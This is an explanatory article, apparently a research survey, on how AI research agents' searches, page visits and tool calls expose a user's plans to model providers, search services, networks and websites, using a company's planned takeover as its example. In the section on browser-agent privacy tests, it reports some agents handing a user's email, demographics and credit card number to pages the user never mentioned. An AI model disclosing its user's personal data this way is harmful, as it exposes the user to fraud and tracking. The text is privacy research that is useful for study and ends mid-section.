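# What an AI Agent's Queries Reveal to Outside Observers

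## What a query is and what it can give away

An AI agent that researches a question on the internet has to send requests to computers that other people run. Each request reveals to those people something about what the user wants to know, and a series of requests can reveal what the user means to do with the answer. Engineers and privacy researchers have studied this kind of disclosure in ordinary web use for decades. Since 2025, several research groups have also measured it in AI agents.

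Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps is considering buying a smaller rival. Nobody has made an offer, and only a few directors know of the idea. They ask the company's research agent for advice, and it starts by checking the rival's debts. It searches for news of the rival's bonds and bank loans and opens the rival's latest accounts. An onlooker learns little from this, because suppliers check a firm's debts before giving it credit, and lenders, investors, journalists and some job applicants check them too.

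Next the agent looks for the change-of-control clauses in the rival's loan agreements, which let a lender demand repayment if the company gets a new owner. Far fewer people have a reason to read those. A bondholder might, or a lawyer drafting a similar contract, but an obvious reason is that the reader expects the company to change hands. Then the agent looks up how large a combined share of the pump market has to be before the competition authority examines a merger. Even if this search doesn't name the rival, it shows that the asker is thinking about a merger among pump makers, which the lawyer drafting a contract has no need to do.

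Someone who sees all three lookups, and knows that they come from another pump maker, can make a good guess at the plan, even though the rival's accounts, its main loan agreements and the merger rules may all be public. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021), a guide to the privacy of domain-name lookups, makes the same point with the example of Alcoholics Anonymous, whose website is open to everyone, though the fact that a particular person visited it should stay private.

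### Agents, queries and observers

A query is any request for information that one party sends to another. Searches, database lookups, document requests and web page fetches all count, so typing the rival's name into a search box and opening its accounts are both queries. The query stream is the series of queries, in time order, that one asker sends while working on a task.

A research agent is an AI system that answers a request by planning and carrying out its own searches and page visits over many steps. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) contrasts these systems, which change their plans as they read, with older tools that follow a fixed workflow. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop, in which the agent breaks the user's request into smaller queries, sends them to a search service,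 extracts evidence from the returned pages, and decides whether it needs more. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer research agents, and free ones such as GPT Researcher can run on a user's own machine.

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To reach the outside world, it writes a tool call, a structured request that the agent's software passes to a search service, a database or some other program. In the research agent that *DeepPlanner* (2025) describes, a tool call consists of a function name and its arguments. For a web search, the argument is the list of things to search for. The pump maker's agent would call the search function with the rival's name and the words "change of control".

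*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides an agent's work into five actions (plan, search, read, analyse and synthesise), of which only searching and reading bring in evidence from outside. The other three actions stay with whoever runs the agent and its model. But the plan determines the next search, so an outsider who sees only the searches and page visits still sees the planning indirectly.

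An observer is any party other than the asker that can see some part of the query stream. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) limits the term to parties that have at least tacit permission to see a message, such as the recipient and the intermediaries that carry it, and calls an uninvited listener an eavesdropper. The wider definition is more useful here because a search service that has permission to read the agent's words may learn more than an eavesdropper on the line.

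### The path of one lookup

Suppose the agent searches for the rival's loan agreement and then opens a page from the results. The search service matches the words of the query against an index of pages it has already collected, and returns a list of titles, short extracts and addresses. An ordinary search service has to read the words to match them, so encryption can hide them on the way to the service but not from the service itself.

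To open one of the pages, the agent's computer needs a numerical address for the website, because networks route traffic by number. The domain name system, or DNS, translates names such as example.com into these addresses. The computer sends the name to a server called a recursive resolver, whose operator may be an internet provider, an employer or a public service such as Google Public DNS. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the servers for example.com. In the original design, the resolver sends the full name at every stage, even to the root server, which needs only the last part. A later extension lets the resolver send each server only the part of the name that server needs.

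A resolver receives nearly all of the lookups, but it stores recent answers and so passes only some lookups on to other servers. Wicinski reported in 2021 that almost all of this traffic was still unencrypted, although encryption was spreading.

The agent's computer then opens a connection to the website. Most sites now use TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with "https". It hides the contents of the page and everything in the address after the site's name. The name itself has usually stayed visible because the computer's opening message includes it unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues) sets out a standard that encrypts this message too. A listener can still tell which hosting provider the computer is contacting, but the message no longer reveals which of the provider's sites it is requesting. An unencrypted DNS lookup can still reveal the name,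 and so can a numerical address that belongs to only one site.

The website decrypts the request to answer it. How many copies of the query survive depends partly on where in the request its words appear. Search words commonly go in the web address, after a question mark. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) warns that servers and intermediaries are more likely to log addresses than request bodies, and that addresses also turn up in bookmarks. It defines a new type of request that lets the sender put the words in the body. This should reduce stray copies, though the server that answers the query reads the words either way.

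### Topic, question, plan and asker

A query can reveal its topic, the specific question, the plan behind it, and who is asking. In the acquisition, the topic is the rival's finances, and the question is whether the rival's lenders could demand repayment if somebody bought it. The plan is to buy the rival. The asker is the pump maker, though an observer with better information could identify a particular office or director.

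Different observers learn different things from a query. An internet provider may know whose connection it is and see a visit to a competition authority's website, without learning which rule the visitor read. A search service has the exact question but may not know who asked it if the request came through an intermediary. Knowing who asked changes what an observer can infer from everything else, so a search for the rival's change-of-control clauses means something different from its closest competitor than from its own lawyers.

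Unlike the topic and the question, the plan may never appear in any query, so an observer has to infer it. One question can serve several plans. For example, a speculator who expects somebody else to bid for the rival would read the same clauses. The strength of the inference depends largely on how many people would send the same query for other reasons. Wicinski gives two extreme examples from DNS. A lookup of a well-known web-statistics domain reveals very little, because so many websites use the service. A request for a domain's mail-server records probably means that the asker wants to send email to someone there, and if few people use that domain, the lookup also indicates the recipient.

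Intent leakage occurs when an observer works out, from an agent's queries, the agent's question or the plan behind it. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks that mix private company documents with web searches, uses the term more narrowly. A language model acting as the adversary sees only the web queries, in time order, and guesses which questions the agent is researching. In a separate step, the same model compares the guesses with the true question. The score therefore covers the question but not the plan.

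An agent can also leak confidential facts by typing them into a query. If the pump maker's agent searched for "financing for a £40 million bid" and the sum came from a board paper, the query would reveal part of that paper. Gurung and colleagues measure such leaks separately, by testing whether the adversary can answer questions about the private documents or state true facts from them unprompted. They rank intent leakage as the weakest form, but allow that it may matter for business-critical questions. The ranking makes sense for a company mainly worried about its documents. In a planned takeover, intent leakage could well be the most serious form, since the plan may be worth more to an outsider than any figure in the files.

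An observer can combine the two kinds of leak. In the benchmark's main illustration, an agent working for an invented company, Lee's Market, searches twice for the growth of the company's online traffic in 2020. A third search, on a different question, contains the figure 15%, which the agent has taken from a private document. The observer infers from the first two searches that 15% is how much the traffic grew. Privacy lawyers and researchers call it the mosaic effect when items that reveal little individually reveal much more together.

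Keeping confidential facts out of queries does not protect the plan, however. *SPILLage* (2026), which studies agents that act on websites for a user, distinguishes personal details that the task needs from those it does not. One of the paper's sample tasks is to find affordable glucose test strips on Amazon. An agent that shares only what this task needs still reveals to the shop that someone probably has diabetes. Similarly, the pump maker's agent has to ask about change-of-control clauses to learn about them.

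### Words, metadata and sequence

An observer can learn from a query's words, its metadata, and the order and timing of the whole stream of queries. The words reveal the most when the observer can read them, and they often state the question outright.

Metadata means the facts about a request other than its content, such as its sender, destination, time and size. The network observer that Jeong and colleagues study sees only metadata. It can see which sites an agent contacts, when it contacts them and how much data passes, but not full web addresses, page contents, the user's request or the agent's search terms. Drawing inferences from this kind of information is called traffic analysis, and Cooper and colleagues include encrypted traffic in their definition. For example, a visit to a competition authority's site a few minutes after a visit to a rival's investor site can suggest what the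 user is researching, even if the observer can't read either site's pages.

The order and timing of an agent's queries reveal information that no single query contains. The pump maker's agent moved from debts to contract terms to merger rules, roughly as a buyer's advisers might, and a shuffled list of the same sites would not show that order. Timing also helps an observer group queries, since thirty lookups from one connection within two minutes probably serve one task. To use order and timing, the observer has to link the queries to each other, which is harder for a website that receives one visit than for a resolver that receives nearly all the lookups. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found that the pages an agent chooses to open also reflect its user's private task, even when the agent sends no sensitive text.

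### Read-only research

Read-only research means gathering information without intending to change anything in the outside world. Each of the pump maker's lookups qualifies. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for the requests that browsers and web servers exchange, defines a similar category. It classes a request as "safe" if the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server, as with an ordinary request for a page. The category exists so that automated programs, such as the crawlers that build search indexes, can fetch pages without risk of doing harm.

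According to the same standard, most servers add every request to an access log, even a safe one, and the safe request sent by clicking an advertisement will often charge the advertiser's account. Under the standard, the server is responsible for these effects and the client is not accountable for them. "Safe" therefore describes only what the client asked for, and a safe request can still have effects and be noticed.

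Others can observe research even when it changes nothing, since at least the search service and the website have to receive the request. How much they can infer from it is much less obvious. If they infer enough, they could profit. A trader who guessed that the pump maker planned to bid for its rival could buy the rival's shares before the offer raised their price, and the rival could start looking for a friendlier buyer. Acting on knowledge of someone else's intended action before they can carry it out is called front-running. Jeong and colleagues list competitor analysis and interest in mergers among the company research at risk, and suggest that internet providers or data brokers might sell what they learn to competitors. They present this as a scenario and do not document a sale. Whether others can observe a search and profit from it also matters to a company deciding which searches its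 agent may run without asking first.

Both questions matter more when software issues the searches. A person looking into the rival might run a handful of searches and then call a lawyer. The agents that Jeong and colleagues tested in 2025 visited between 70 and 140 different domains for a single request, in a short burst, and dozens of those visits were marginal or redundant and added nothing to the final report. Newer agents may browse more or less, but each extra site gives one more party a record of the visit, and the burst makes the visits easier to group. An agent may also have access to the user's emails and files when it writes its queries, and the user may never look at what it sent.

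Some organisations run their agents on their own machines to keep such material private, and this does keep the request and the files away from an outside AI company. But the agent then browses through the organisation's own connection, so the organisation's internet provider can see which sites it visits. An agent hosted by an AI company would browse from that company's servers instead.

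## Who can see an agent's queries and tool calls

A single research step by the pump maker's agent can pass through the computers of eight or nine organisations. Which organisations these are depends mainly on where the agent's language model and web browser run. Each can run on the pump maker's own machine or in an AI company's data centre.

### The parties along the route

The model provider, the company that runs the language model, sees the most. At each step of a task, the agent's software sends the model the user's request and what the agent has found so far, and the model replies with the next tool call. The provider therefore receives the words of every search, the text of the pages returned, and often the reasoning that connects one search to the next. The provider may be able to read in the director's request that the pump maker wants to buy its rival, while observers further along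 have to guess.

The software that runs this loop handles the same material. Many developers log each model reply and tool call to find out why an agent went wrong, and some send these logs to an outside monitoring company. That company, which the pump maker may never have heard of, can end up with a full transcript of the research.

The search service receives the agent's queries and can see which account sent them. A company that runs its own agent generally has to open an account with a search service and send a secret key with every search, which ties the searches to its billing details. Some services answer from their own index, while others forward the query to a larger search engine, which may see only the search service as the sender.

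When the agent opens a result, the companies that run the domain-name resolver and the network, such as an office's internet provider, can normally see which site it visits but not which page. But Jeong and colleagues found that a network observer can infer much of the user's request from the metadata.

Many websites also place a content-delivery network, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, between themselves and their visitors. These companies keep copies of web pages on servers around the world so that the pages load faster. If a site is encrypted, the company normally decrypts each request on its own servers, so it sees the full address and the page. It may also serve thousands of other sites. If the rival's investor pages and a law firm's guide to merger rules use the same content-delivery network, the operator could connect two visits that the site owners would think were unrelated.

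The website logs the page the agent requests. Most commercial pages also contain code from outside companies that measure traffic, sell advertising or record what visitors do. If the agent uses a full browser, this code runs as it would for a human visitor, and the browser contacts those companies directly. An agent that only downloads the text of a page avoids contacting most of them.

The agent may also call a tool that somebody else operates, such as a subscription database of loan agreements. Wherever the agent runs, the operator receives the whole tool call and usually knows who is asking, because the customer has to log in.

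Every party in the table below also learns when a request reaches it. The last two columns describe common practice, but a business contract may set tighter limits.

| Party | Query words | Sites and pages | Who is asking | Usually keeps | May pass on to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All, plus the user's request | Every page the model reads | The account holder | Conversations, often until the user deletes them | Suppliers; courts |
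| Agent software and logging services | All | All | The customer, if the logs include a name or account | Model replies and tool calls | Outside monitoring companies |
| Search service | All search words | The results it returned | The account that pays | Query logs | A larger search engine |
| Further search engine | The words forwarded to it | The results it returned | Often only the search service | Query logs | Owners of sites in the results |
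| Domain-name resolver | None | Site names | A network address | Lookup logs, often briefly | Other domain-name servers |
| Network operator | None, if the traffic is encrypted | Site names or numerical addresses | The subscriber | Connection records | Authorities with legal powers |
| Content-delivery network | Words typed into its clients' sites | Full page addresses on those sites | A network address and cookies | Request logs | The website's owner |
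| Website and its trackers | Words typed into the site | Pages on that site; trackers cover many sites | A network address, cookies and any login | Access logs and visitor profiles | Advertising and analytics companies |
| Operator of a connected tool | The function name and arguments | Records opened in the tool | The account holder | Usage logs | Its own suppliers |

### Local agents and cloud agents

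People often call an agent local when only its browser runs on the user's machine. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial products in which a language model operates a web browser. Seven worked only with a model on someone else's servers. The eighth, Browser Use, is open source and lets users choose a model on their own machine.

Perplexity's Comet, Amazon's Nova Act and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome ran the browser on the user's computer and sent data from it to a remote model. ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director ran both the browser and the model remotely.

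If the pump maker runs both the model and the browser on its own machine, the model provider no longer sees the research, but the search service, the resolver, the internet provider and the websites still handle traffic that comes directly from the pump maker's own account or network address. Moving only the model to a provider's servers exposes the research to the most parties, because it adds an observer with a nearly complete view and removes none of the others.

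Moving the browser to the cloud as well removes some observers. The pump maker's internet provider now sees only an encrypted connection to the AI company, and the pump maker's usual resolver no longer receives the names of the sites. The AI company's resolver and network suppliers handle that traffic instead, mixed with traffic from the AI company's other customers. The search service and the websites receive requests from the AI company rather than from the pump maker.

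This pooling limits what the rival can learn from its access log. A visit to the page with the loan agreements from the pump maker's office would point to one company, but a visit from OpenAI's servers shows only that somebody using ChatGPT, perhaps a lender or a student, wanted the page. The rival still learns that someone is interested, and repeated visits to a rarely read page could make it suspicious. Pooling also puts the AI company in an unusual position, because it may be handling research for the bidder, the target and their banks at the same time.

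Cookies can partly undo the pooling of users behind shared addresses. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser and reads back on the next visit. Ukani and colleagues built a test site that tried to store such data and recover it in a later session. All three cloud browsers and Comet kept at least some of it by default. A website could therefore recognise the same user's agent when it returned from a shared address, though a cookie alone wouldn't supply a name. Director didn't tell its users about the stored data or let them delete it.

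An agent can also tell a website who the user is. For several tests, the researchers told each agent about an invented user named Sarah, then asked it to find the cheapest pair of shoes in a fake shop they had built. The shop linked to pages on other domains, which the user had never mentioned. Some of these pages offered a discount in return for personal details, or withheld the price until the details were entered. Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic tool that controls a whole desktop, and Director gave the pages Sarah's email address, postcode, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race. Director also gave her credit card number. Claude for Chrome disclosed only her age and postcode, and only when a page withheld the price. Most of the others entered made-up details or reported that they couldn't get the price.

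The researchers counted 30 problems across their 15 measurements, with two to seven in each product. They included only problems that the user would not have met in the ordinary browser on which the agent was built. Seven of the 30 were the use of a remote model. Four agents accepted every cookie in at least one test, and Nova Act and Browser Use restricted cross-site tracking less than Chrome does. Comet did better than an ordinary browser in one respect, because it blocked all the analytics code on a test page. These results describe the products in autumn 2025, and by December the makers had fixed or begun to investigate some of the faults.

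### Trackers on chatbot websites

Someone who gives an agent a task through a chatbot's website can reveal the task's subject before the agent searches for anything. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on 20 popular chatbot sites and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each. They recorded everything Chrome sent until the chatbot finished answering, then searched the recordings for the prompt, its keywords, the page title, the conversation's web address, and the account holder's name and email address, including encoded and scrambled versions of each.

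Seventeen of the 20 sites shared information with at least one outside company, and the researchers counted 47 such companies in all. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted none. Gemini sent data to Google Analytics, but the researchers did not count this as outside sharing because Google owns both.

Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records visits so that a site's owner can replay them. The text included the whole prompt, parts of the answer, and the user's name and email address when they appeared on screen. Genspark also sent the full prompt to Google Maps to display a map.

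Most of the other leaks were less direct. Fifteen sites gave outside companies the conversation's web address or an identifier for the conversation. Recipients can use either one to link other data to the same conversation, though neither reveals the words. Anyone who has the address of a publicly shared conversation can open it. Some sites also put words from the prompt into the page title, which many trackers collect automatically. A title such as "Change-of-control clauses" next to the rival's name would reveal the pump maker's question.

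On Claude, the title went to Intercom, which supplies customer-support chat windows. Intercom also received the user's name and email address as soon as the page loaded, even if the user never used the chat window. It therefore had both a keyword from the prompt and the identity of the person who wrote it.

Seven of the sites offered a private mode, and in private sessions no outside company received any of the content or identity information that the researchers looked for. But the three sites that sent conversation text to Clarity had no such mode.

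The study used one prompt and ran one session in each mode. It measured what the browser sent, so it could not detect anything a chatbot company later shared from its own servers.

A user would not have learned much of this from the sites' privacy policies. All 20 policies allowed some sharing, for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support. Eight did not name the outside companies that Jazlan and colleagues saw in the traffic. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Clarity. Claude and OpenRouter listed many of the companies and described the data each received. Duck.ai strips users' network addresses before it forwards their requests to AI companies, which gives its users some of the benefit of pooling.

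### ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console

In September 2025, website owners began to find strange entries in Google Search Console, a service that shows them which Google searches their site appeared in. Most entries are a few words long, but the consultant Jason Packer found about 200 that read like requests to a chatbot, some of them very personal, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*. Each of these began with the address of a ChatGPT page.

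Packer and another consultant, Slobodan Manić, spent weeks trying to reproduce the problem. According to TechSpot, they found that one version of ChatGPT's prompt box had a setting, "hints=search", that made the chatbot search the web for nearly every prompt. A bug in the box also appeared to add the address of an OpenAI page to the front of the query. Google split that address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", so sites that ranked highly for those words appeared in the results. The sites' owners then found the query in their reports.

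ChatGPT normally turns a prompt into a few search terms. Packer concluded that this step had failed and that ChatGPT had used the whole prompt as the query. He also reasoned that the queries had gone through Google's ordinary search, because queries sent through a private connection would not appear in Search Console. This matched earlier reports that OpenAI was automatically scraping Google's search results.

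OpenAI told the news site Ars Technica that it knew of the problem and had fixed an error that temporarily affected how it routed a small number of search queries. It did not directly confirm that the entries were its users' prompts or say how many queries were affected. According to BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places*, OpenAI also neither confirmed nor denied scraping Google. Packer was not completely certain, and neither he nor Manić knew whether the fix had stopped every way prompts could leak. Still, the repeated address and OpenAI's statement about a routing error make their explanation the most likely one.

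If they are right, users' words reached the owners of websites that neither the users nor ChatGPT had visited. The bug made this worse by sending whole prompts, but Search Console also shows site owners ordinary search terms in normal operation. The rival's investor page would probably rank well in a search for its own change-of-control clauses. If the pump maker's search service forwarded that query to Google, the rival might see the words in its Search Console report even if the agent never opened the page. Google leaves some rare queries out of these reports, so the rival could not count on seeing this one.

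Marketers now look for such entries. In Search Engine Land's *How to see AI search prompts inside Google Search Console*, the consultant Chris Long filters the reports for queries of ten words or more and uses Claude to find patterns in them. One pattern he found was that people kept asking about a publicity problem more than three years old. He concedes that he has no direct evidence that the queries came from AI systems and that people may just be typing longer searches.

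Practical Ecommerce points out that some long queries with many appearances could come from software that companies use to track chatbot answers. If so, the reports would show a site owner what competitors are monitoring.

### How websites recognise agents

A website's owner can learn more from a visit if they know whether a person or an agent made it. The simplest sign is the name in the request's User-Agent field, where browsers and other programs identify themselves. Some AI companies publish the names their software uses. OpenAI, for example, uses "ChatGPT-User" for pages that ChatGPT fetches on a user's behalf and "GPTBot" for the crawler that gathers training material. The owner can infer very little from a GPTBot visit, but a ChatGPT-User visit suggests that somebody has just asked a question to which the page seemed relevant.

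Any program can leave out its name or use a false one, and an agent that operates an ordinary browser may send only the browser's name and version. Even these can be distinctive. Ukani and colleagues found from the version Director sent that its copy of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, was 16 major releases out of date, so few human visitors would have had the same one.

Signed requests are much harder to fake. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a general standard for signing web requests, and its Web Bot Auth working group has been adapting the method for automated visitors. ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests in 2025. A signature proves which company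 operates the agent but does not identify the user, so it does not separate one customer's requests from another's.

Websites can also look for signs of software in a visitor's behaviour, such as requests from a data centre, several pages opened within a second or two, or a form filled in with an obvious placeholder. Several of the agents that Ukani and colleagues tested entered placeholder email addresses. Some developers try to make their agents less conspicuous. Browser Use automatically accepts requests to send notifications in order to hinder fingerprinting, according to a comment in its source code. Fingerprinting is the practice of recognising a browser by its unusual combination of settings.

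A website's operator sees only the agent's visits to that site. A content-delivery network may see a burst of requests across dozens of sites, which gives it better evidence that they come from an agent and more queries from which to infer the agent's task.

### How courts obtain provider logs

An AI company's records can reach outsiders through a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the user. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined the case. The publishers asked for ChatGPT logs that could show how the chatbot used their work.

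On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI had proposed to search the logs and hand over only conversations involving the publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had rejected that proposal, and Stein agreed with her. Conversations unrelated to the publishers could still matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

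Wang found that three safeguards protected the users' privacy well enough. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists them: a reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order that restricts how the parties can use the material. These measures protect a user's identity better than a user's plans. A request for advice on buying the rival would still describe the purchase after the director's name was removed, and the publishers' lawyers could read it.

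In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The logs predated OpenAI's filter to stop the chatbot from reproducing protected text. In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what their lawyers called hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In August, OpenAI denied that it had broken an order to preserve evidence or misrepresented its ability to search its records (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

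An order to preserve evidence can require a company to keep logs it would otherwise delete, so logs may be kept past the published deletion period. An organisation that runs its own model leaves no conversation log with a provider, but courts can demand records from the organisation itself, its search service or its internet provider. Police in the United States have also asked search companies to identify everyone who searched for a particular term.

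## How an observer infers a goal from a series of queries

Suppose an analyst at the pump maker's search service sees the three lookups and wants to know whether a bid is coming. The analyst needs to estimate how likely a bid seemed before the lookups, and how much more often companies planning a bid make such lookups than other companies do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines these two estimates.

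### Bayes' rule for the takeover

Let G stand for the pump maker planning to bid for the rival, and let "not G" cover every other explanation of its searches. The prior, P(G), is the probability that the analyst gives to G before seeing any queries. Dividing P(G) by P(not G) gives the prior odds, so a prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. For a query q, P(q | G) is the probability that the pump maker would send q if it planned a bid, and P(q | not G) is the probability that it would send q otherwise. The likelihood ratio of q is P(q | G) divided by P(q | not G). If the three queries have likelihood ratios L₁, L₂ and L₃, then:

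posterior odds of G = prior odds of G × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

The posterior odds are the odds after the analyst has seen the queries. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b). The table uses invented numbers and a prior of 1%.

| Query | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bid given this query alone | Probability given this query and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's debts | 5 | 5% | 5% |
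| Change-of-control clauses | 20 | 17% | 50% |
| Market share that triggers a merger review | 4 | 4% | 80% |

The ratios multiply to 400, so the final odds are 400 to 99, or about 80%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the queries are independent once the analyst knows whether G is true, and these probably aren't. A pump maker that reads a rival's change-of-control clauses for another reason, perhaps because it expects someone else to bid, also has reason to look up the merger rules. The merger query is therefore weaker evidence for G than it would be on its own. If the last two queries have a combined ratio of 30 instead of 80, the odds fall to 150 to 99, a probability of about 60%.

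Dependence between queries can also strengthen the evidence. Many pump makers might read a rival's loan terms while negotiating their own loans, or look up merger rules after a deal in the news, but very few would do both in one afternoon unless they were considering a bid. The ratio for the pair would then be more than 80.

"Not G" also hides differences between the other explanations. If the analyst lists the possible goals as G₁, G₂ and so on, and writes Q for the whole series of queries, the probability of any goal Gᵢ is:

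P(Gᵢ | Q) = P(Q | Gᵢ) P(Gᵢ) / the sum of P(Q | Gⱼ) P(Gⱼ) over every goal Gⱼ on the list

The three queries would be evidence for both a planned bid and preparation for somebody else's bid, but would barely help the analyst tell which was happening.

### The mosaic effect

None of the three queries alone raises the probability of a bid above 17%, but together they raise it to 80%. In this simplest form of the mosaic effect, each query multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. The probability stays low until the combined evidence outweighs the initial odds of 99 to 1 against. The effect is stronger when the combination is itself unusual, or when one query is needed to interpret another, as with the 15% figure in the Lee's Market example.

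Gurung and colleagues use a similar idea to penalise agents during training. They trained a small model to estimate the probability that a set of queries leaks private information. The penalty for each new batch of queries is the larger of two numbers: how far the batch's own probability exceeds 50%, and how much the batch raises the probability for the recent series as a whole, ignoring any rise below 50%.

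If each query is treated as a batch, this penalty would fall almost entirely on the merger query in the example with invented probabilities of a bid. On its own, that query is the weakest of the three, but it raises the running total from 50% to 80%. If the agent had sent the queries in reverse order, the whole penalty would have fallen on the search for the rival's debts. Which query gets blamed for a mosaic therefore depends partly on which one came last.

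The mosaic theory comes from intelligence work and American secrecy law. The law and policy site Just Security calls it a fundamental principle of intelligence gathering. It is best known for its use in government decisions to classify documents or withhold them from Freedom of Information Act requesters. Gurung and colleagues credit David Pozen's 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article on these cases. The US government has relied on the theory more often since the September 2001 attacks. Supreme Court Justices Samuel Alito and Sonia Sotomayor have also supported a version for surveillance that considers how long the monitoring lasted and what it gathered.

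Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that the theory describes something real but points out that people usually use it as an argument. An official can claim that almost any document might complete somebody's mosaic. Bayes' rule gives a way to test that claim. A new item changes the odds of a suspected plan only if, given what the observer already has, the item is more or less likely under that plan than under the alternatives. This is true however large the collection is.

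### Two measures of leakage

The calculation so far applies to one observed series of queries. A company choosing between two research agents would want to know how much each leaks on average across all the goals the company might have. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) defines two common measures. Let g be a possible goal, s a possible series of queries, and P(s) the overall probability of seeing s.

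Mutual information is the average amount by which the stream reduces the observer's uncertainty about the goal:

mutual information = the sum, over every g and s, of P(g) P(s | g) log₂ [P(s | g) / P(s)]

The unit is the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The other measure is the observer's chance of naming the goal correctly in one try. Before seeing any queries, the best guess is the most likely goal, so the chance is the largest P(g). Afterwards, the observer picks the most likely goal for whichever stream appears:

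chance of a correct guess = the sum, over every s, of the largest value of P(g) P(s | g)

The leakage is the factor by which the chance has risen. Researchers often take its logarithm and call the result min-entropy leakage.

These measures can rank two agents differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pump maker is equally likely to be targeting any of eight rivals, four German and four Italian. A discreet agent never names the target but always looks up the merger rules of the target's country. A careless agent uses search terms that fit all eight rivals, but types the target's name in one task out of four.

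In every task, the discreet agent's queries halve the observer's list of eight possible goals. This leaks one bit and raises the observer's chance of guessing the goal from 12.5% to 25%. The careless agent's queries identify the goal in a quarter of its tasks, which leaks three bits, and leak nothing in the rest. It leaks only 0.75 bits on average, but the observer's chance of a correct guess is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/8, or about 34%. The careless agent therefore leaks less by mutual information but more by the one-guess measure.

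*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) explains that mutual information, which is an average, suits engineers who send many messages over the same channel. An attacker, however, may see only one output or a few. A system that gives an attacker the whole cryptographic key one time in eight still looks largely secure by that measure. For the same reason, a company worried about one large acquisition should probably give more weight to the one-guess measure.

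Even that measure does not account for the loss from a wrong guess. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) describes a more general method, in which a gain function assigns a value to each combination of guess and secret. The function can reward a partly correct guess, allow several tries or penalise errors. Suppose a trader gains £1 million by buying the rival's shares ahead of a real bid and loses £2 million if there is no bid. The trade makes money on average only if the probability of a bid is above two thirds, so the trader should buy at 80% but not at 60%. In the takeover example, the decision therefore depends on whether the analyst treated the last two queries as independent.

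A company also rarely knows what an observer believed beforehand, so it may want a limit that holds for any prior. Mestel shows that if a system has no randomness, seeing its output multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most the number of different outputs the observer could see. The discreet agent has two possible query streams, so seeing one can at most double the observer's chance.

This limit becomes less reassuring as an exchange gets longer. A website can choose what an agent reads and then watch what the agent does next. Mestel proves that in systems where both sides make such choices and neither behaves randomly, the maximum leakage in bits grows either in proportion to the length of the exchange or only with its logarithm, which is much slower. Mestel describes logarithmic growth as safe and proportional growth as dangerous, but leaves open the case of systems that behave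 partly at random, which include most agents built on language models.

### Goal recognition by planning

An observer still has to estimate the likelihoods. A search company could count how often known bidders and other customers sent similar queries. An observer without such records could work out how a sensible person would pursue each goal and compare that with what the asker did. Computer scientists call this goal recognition or plan recognition.

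Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, start with a list of possible goals, the available actions and the effort each action takes. Planning software finds the least effort needed to reach each goal, and then the least effort needed if the plan must include the observed actions in the right order. If the two amounts are equal, the goal stays on the list. In one example, somebody starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees them move from A to B and later from F to G. Shortest routes to I and K can include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

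This filter can narrow the list quickly. In one set of tests, the software had to identify which of about 20 words somebody was spelling with lettered blocks. About ten words remained with a tenth of the moves observed, and about two with half observed. But a single wasted step can eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner therefore suggested weighting each goal by how much longer its plan becomes when it includes the observed steps, because the further somebody has strayed from the best plan for a goal, the less likely that goal is.

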